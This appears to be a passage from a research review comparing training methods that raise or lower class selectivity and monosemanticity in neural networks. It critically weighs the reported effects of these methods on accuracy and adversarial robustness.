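Gated training lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost two points, although Liang and colleagues describe it as involving no sacrifice in accuracy. A shortage of filters may explain the drop. ResNet18 has 512 filters in its last layer for 1,000 classes, and the entries of its final table add up to only about 820, less than one full filter per class. ResNet20 had more than six per class. Accuracy may also have dropped because a third of the epochs went to the gated task, leaving fewer for ordinary training.

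The CIFAR-10 result is still hard to reconcile with that of the selectivity regularizer, which lowered ResNet20's accuracy as soon as it raised selectivity in the last three layers. One difference is that the gate practically forces the filters to cover all the classes, because the output layer would receive no signal for a class without filters, whereas the regularizer allows every unit to prefer the same class. The gate may also have raised selectivity less, but Liang and colleagues don't report the selectivity index.

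They also trained a separate classifier to detect adversarial images from the network's activations. With 2,000 training images per class, the detector had a lower error rate on the gated network than on the ordinary one, both for PGD images (3.25% versus 4.08%) and for FGSM images (3.84% versus 4.15%). Better detection doesn't make the network itself harder to fool, and the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector.

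More direct evidence comes from two attacks that use only the network's output probabilities, one of which alters a single pixel. They fooled the ordinary network on 14% and 15% of images, and each fooled the gated network on 2%. This agrees with the finding that more selective networks resist attacks better. But the rates are all whole percentages, so the test may have used as few as 100 images. Liang and colleagues also don't report how often FGSM or PGD fooled the gated network.

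### Starting with a negative bias

A monosemantic unit responds to one feature, which need not be a class. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) studied such units using a task in which every feature was known. Each input contained about 8 of 512 possible features, compressed into 64 numbers by a fixed random matrix. A network with 1,024 hidden units had to recover the 512 feature values.

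They scored each unit by dividing its response to the feature it responds to most by the sum of its responses to all features, and called units scoring above 0.999 monosemantic. This measure is much stricter than the selectivity index. A unit that responds equally to only two of 200 classes has a selectivity index of 0.99 but would score 0.5 here.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each. The monosemantic units had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input before the ReLU, so a negative bias keeps the unit silent when the input is weak. If a unit's own feature contributes 0.8 and each unrelated feature contributes 0.1, a bias of −0.3 keeps the unit silent when only three unrelated features are present but still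 lets it respond to its own feature.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1, low enough that no unit was active. Inactive ReLUs can't learn, so the researchers slowly moved the biases towards zero until units became active, then stopped doing this for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

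The best network trained with L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the activations, was about as monosemantic as the network with negative initial biases, and its loss was no lower. A strong L1 penalty makes training trade off task loss against activation size, while the initial biases affect only which solution training finds.

The method reverses the upward shift that can lower the selectivity index. In the earlier bell-curve example, moving the unit's input down by 1 would raise its index from 0.46 to 0.65. Starting an image classifier with negative shifts might therefore raise class selectivity without a regularizer, and would help show whether selectivity itself lowers accuracy.

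The effect on loss depended on the number of units. The task had 512 features, and with more units than that, the networks with negative initial biases had slightly lower losses than the others. With 256 to 512 units their losses were slightly higher, and with 128 or fewer there was no difference. The higher losses fit the idea that specialization hurts performance when units are scarce. But the task requires the networks to output each feature separately, so giving each one its own unit is a natural solution. An image classifier has to combine features, so it may benefit less from specialized units.

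The type of unit also affects how many units specialise. In the clustered task of *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, about 16% of the active ReLU neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster, and about 10% were both aligned and monosemantic, meaning that they also got most of their activity from that cluster. With ReGLU units, which multiply one weighted sum by another that has passed through a ReLU, about 42% of active neurons were both.

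Networks with ReGLU units also needed fewer training examples. This doesn't show that monosemantic neurons caused the improvement, because a ReGLU unit has twice as many input weights and can compute more. The ReGLU networks also had fewer active neurons, about 400 compared with 3,900, and so fewer monosemantic neurons in total.

In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), a penalty on weights made units selective for bands of input frequencies. Suitable input selectivity helped simple units more than units capable of more complex computation, which could compensate for lacking it.

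### Suppressing rarely active neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, argue that networks perform better with fewer monosemantic neurons. In language models of three sizes, they removed a neuron that responded to French text. The loss on French rose less in larger models, which they took as a hint that large models perform well partly because they rely less on such neurons. Another possibility is that larger models have more backups for each neuron.

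Their method needs a measure that works during training without labels. For a neuron with activation z on the current input, it is

φ = (z − m)² / S²

where m and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on earlier inputs. The score is high when the neuron is far from its usual value.

This score measures how rarely a neuron is active. If a neuron outputs 1 for a fraction f of inputs and 0 for the rest, its score when active is (1 − f)/f, which is 1 for a neuron active half of the time and 99 for one active 1% of the time. A neuron that is active for a random 1% of inputs with nothing in common also scores 99.

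During training, the method picks the neuron with the highest score and replaces its output with its mean, so that later layers learn to rely on other neurons. It also has to make the neuron itself less active, which is harder. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1 and outputs 7 for a cat. There are three ways to send a 1 to the next layer:

- Sending a fixed 1 gives the neuron no gradient, so it doesn't change.
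- Subtracting a constant 6 can backfire. If the network needs a stronger cat signal, training raises the output from 1 towards 2 by raising the neuron's activation from 7 towards 8.
- Reversing the sign and adding a constant 8 also gives 1. Now training can raise the output to 2 only by lowering the neuron's activation to 6.

Wang and colleagues use the reversed sign, which the table compares with subtracting a constant. For the tuned version, they also searched over how many neurons to suppress and how strongly.

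| Model and test | Original | Constant subtracted | Sign reversed | Sign reversed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average score on GLUE (language tasks) | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet accuracy | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin-S, ImageNet accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ConvGRU, squared error on rainfall (lower is better) | 309.96 | 310.13 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

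The gains are small, and the evidence for them is modest. Tests of the tuned version against the original gave p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall. The tuned settings came from a search over 25 combinations. The BERT baseline came from the original BERT paper, not from a new run. Two of the nine GLUE scores account for about two thirds of the tuned version's gain on GLUE.

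The ImageNet results also provide little evidence that any benefit comes from reducing monosemanticity. On Swin-B, a training step with the reversed sign slightly lowered the neuron's monosemanticity score, while a step with the constant subtracted raised it, yet the two versions had almost the same accuracy. Any benefit on ImageNet may therefore come from disrupting strong activations, much as dropout does. The versions differ slightly more in their GLUE scores. Wang and colleagues measured the changes in monosemanticity over single updates, so it is unclear how much less monosemantic the finished networks were. They did not test robustness.

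### The opposite recommendation for language models

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reply directly in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, arguing that training should encourage monosemanticity. They first question the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model scored higher than the 6.9-billion one on a proxy for monosemanticity based on each neuron's weights and bias, but the 1-billion model scored lower than the 1.4-billion one. The GPT-2 family showed no consistent trend either.

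They then studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO made the activations for different inputs less alike, which they treat as a sign of greater monosemanticity. To strengthen the effect, they added a penalty on similar activations:

penalty = ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

Each row of Z holds the activations for one input, scaled to length 1, so ZZᵀ contains the cosine similarities between the activations for each pair of inputs. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when the activations for different inputs are all at right angles to each other.

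The penalty improved on plain DPO in every combination of three tests and three models, by 1 to 13 points. On a toxicity test, the share of responses that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria rose from 44% to 56% for Llama-2-7B, from 30% to 43% for its chat version, and from 56% to 57% for Llama-3-8B. Yan and colleagues write that the penalty also beat L1 regularization in every setting, but L1 scored 58% on the toxicity test with Llama-3, one point higher than the penalty. Some of the test sets may have been small. The base model's sycophancy score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%, which would be only five more responses if the test had 45 prompts, as the scores suggest.

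The larger problem is that similarity between inputs doesn't measure monosemanticity. In the earlier example, rotation turned a cat detector and an unselective unit into two weakly selective units, but the cosine similarity between the activations for cats and dogs stayed at 0.83. The penalty therefore can't distinguish features that line up with single units from features spread over several. Yan and colleagues also found greater variance across units, which suggests sparser activations, but a rarely active unit can still respond to several unrelated things.

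*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, contrasts the two papers and calls the question unsettled. The question may be avoidable if the only goal is interpretability. *DUNE* (2026) splits a trained neuron's incoming weights into parts that respond to different things and add up to the original neuron, so the network doesn't need to become more monosemantic during training.

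### Features that match the classes

*Beyond Interpretability* is more relevant to class selectivity, because it scores each unit by the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. It compares ResNet18 networks trained on unlabelled images to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. Applying a ReLU to the final features during this training made them sparser and more class-specific. Fitting a sparse autoencoder to the features after training had a similar effect. In each case, a simple classifier then learned to predict labels from the fixed features.

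With correct labels, the more specialised features did not improve accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 66.8% with ordinary features, 66.7% with the ReLU and 66.2% with the autoencoder. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 1.7 points lower with the ReLU than with ordinary features. But when 90% of the training labels were noisy, ImageNet-100 accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 48.1% with the ReLU and 45.9% with the autoencoder.

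A toy model in the same paper suggests why. It compares a unit that carries one feature, x₁, with a unit that mixes two, x₁ − x₂, on a task with two classes. The mixed unit separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but its advantage shrinks as label noise grows and disappears once the noise rate reaches 25%.

The specialised features also did better on noisy images, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. This seems to contradict Leavitt and Morcos, who found that less selective networks handled corrupted images better. The paper does not test adversarial attacks.

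Its language-model experiment is weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because the paper reports how sparse the updates were but not whether the model's neurons became more monosemantic. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on movie-review sentiment, adding ReLUs to the trainable update lowered the average harmfulness score from 7.90 to 3.53. After fine-tuning on general instructions, adding them hardly changed the score, which went from 6.12 to 6.04.

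### Making neighbouring units alike

Topographic training arranges units on a grid and encourages neighbours to be similar, loosely imitating the layout of the visual cortex. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, applied it to a fully connected layer of 121 units in small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One version penalised differences between neighbours' incoming weights, and the other, differences between their activations. They trained ten networks at each of six penalty strengths.

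Weak penalties kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly, and stronger ones reduced it by up to 3%. The weight version produced units that were active on more images and had more varied responses. Truong and Hasson didn't measure class selectivity, so these units aren't necessarily less selective, but they are less like the rarely active neurons that Wang and colleagues try to suppress.

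These networks lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when the experimenters added noise to the output layer's weights. Redundancy between similar units is a likely reason. The benefit was less clear on noisy images. The weight version usually did better than the activation version on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only when the noise was strong. The weight version matched or beat ordinary networks mainly at the strongest penalty. These comparisons used accuracy relative to that on clean images, which can make less accurate networks look more robust than they are.

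Except at the weakest penalties, the layer's dimensionality fell even though units were active on more images. In the selectivity experiments, by contrast, dimensionality was higher when units responded to more images. Dimensionality and the number of images a unit responds to can therefore change separately, which makes it easier to test their effects on robustness one at a time.

### Which disagreements are real?

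| Method | What it changes | Effect on accuracy | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity regularizer, positive alpha | Raises class selectivity | Lower in every network | Better against the attacks tested; no better on corrupted images |
| Selectivity regularizer, negative alpha | Lowers class selectivity | Up to 2 points higher in ResNet18; little change elsewhere if moderate | Better on corrupted images; worse against attacks |
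| Class-specific gate (Liang and colleagues) | Ties filters in the last convolutional layer to classes | 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-10; 1.9 lower on ImageNet | Better against two attacks that use only output probabilities |
| Negative initial bias (Jermyn and colleagues) | Raises monosemanticity | About the same loss with enough units | Not tested |
| Reversed deactivation (Wang and colleagues) | Suppresses rare, strong activations | Up to 0.9 points higher on GLUE and 0.3 on ImageNet | Not tested |
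| Decorrelation penalty (Yan and colleagues) | Makes activations for different inputs less alike | 1 to 13 points higher on preference tests | Not tested |
| Non-negative features (*Beyond Interpretability*) | Makes final features sparser and more class-specific | 0.1 to 1.7 points lower with correct labels | Better with noisy labels and noisy images |
| Similar weights for neighbours (Truong and Hasson) | Makes nearby units alike and active on more inputs | Up to 3% lower | Better with noisy weights; mixed on noisy images |

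The dispute between Wang and Yan is mostly about measurement. One method suppresses rare activations and the other separates the activations for different inputs, so both could improve a network without contradicting each other. Neither result shows whether neurons with a single meaning help or harm a network.

The toy model results don't contradict the selectivity regularizer results either. A unit that detects wheels is monosemantic because it represents one feature, but a large positive alpha would push it to respond to only one kind of vehicle. A network can therefore benefit from monosemantic units and still lose accuracy when each unit has to represent one class.

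The disagreement about noisy images is probably real, because both sets of experiments measured specialization by class and tested ResNet18 on degraded images. The most likely explanation is that the methods act on different layers. The non-negative features are at the end of the network, where class-specific units are already common, while the regularizer changed every convolutional layer. The ReLU may also filter out weak responses caused by noise, which would help whether or not the features matched the classes.

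The gate and regularizer results also differ on whether forcing late units to specialise must lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that it need not, at least in one layer with several units per class. It doesn't show that a whole network could become highly selective without losing accuracy, and the drop in accuracy on ImageNet suggests that even one layer can have too few units for its classes.
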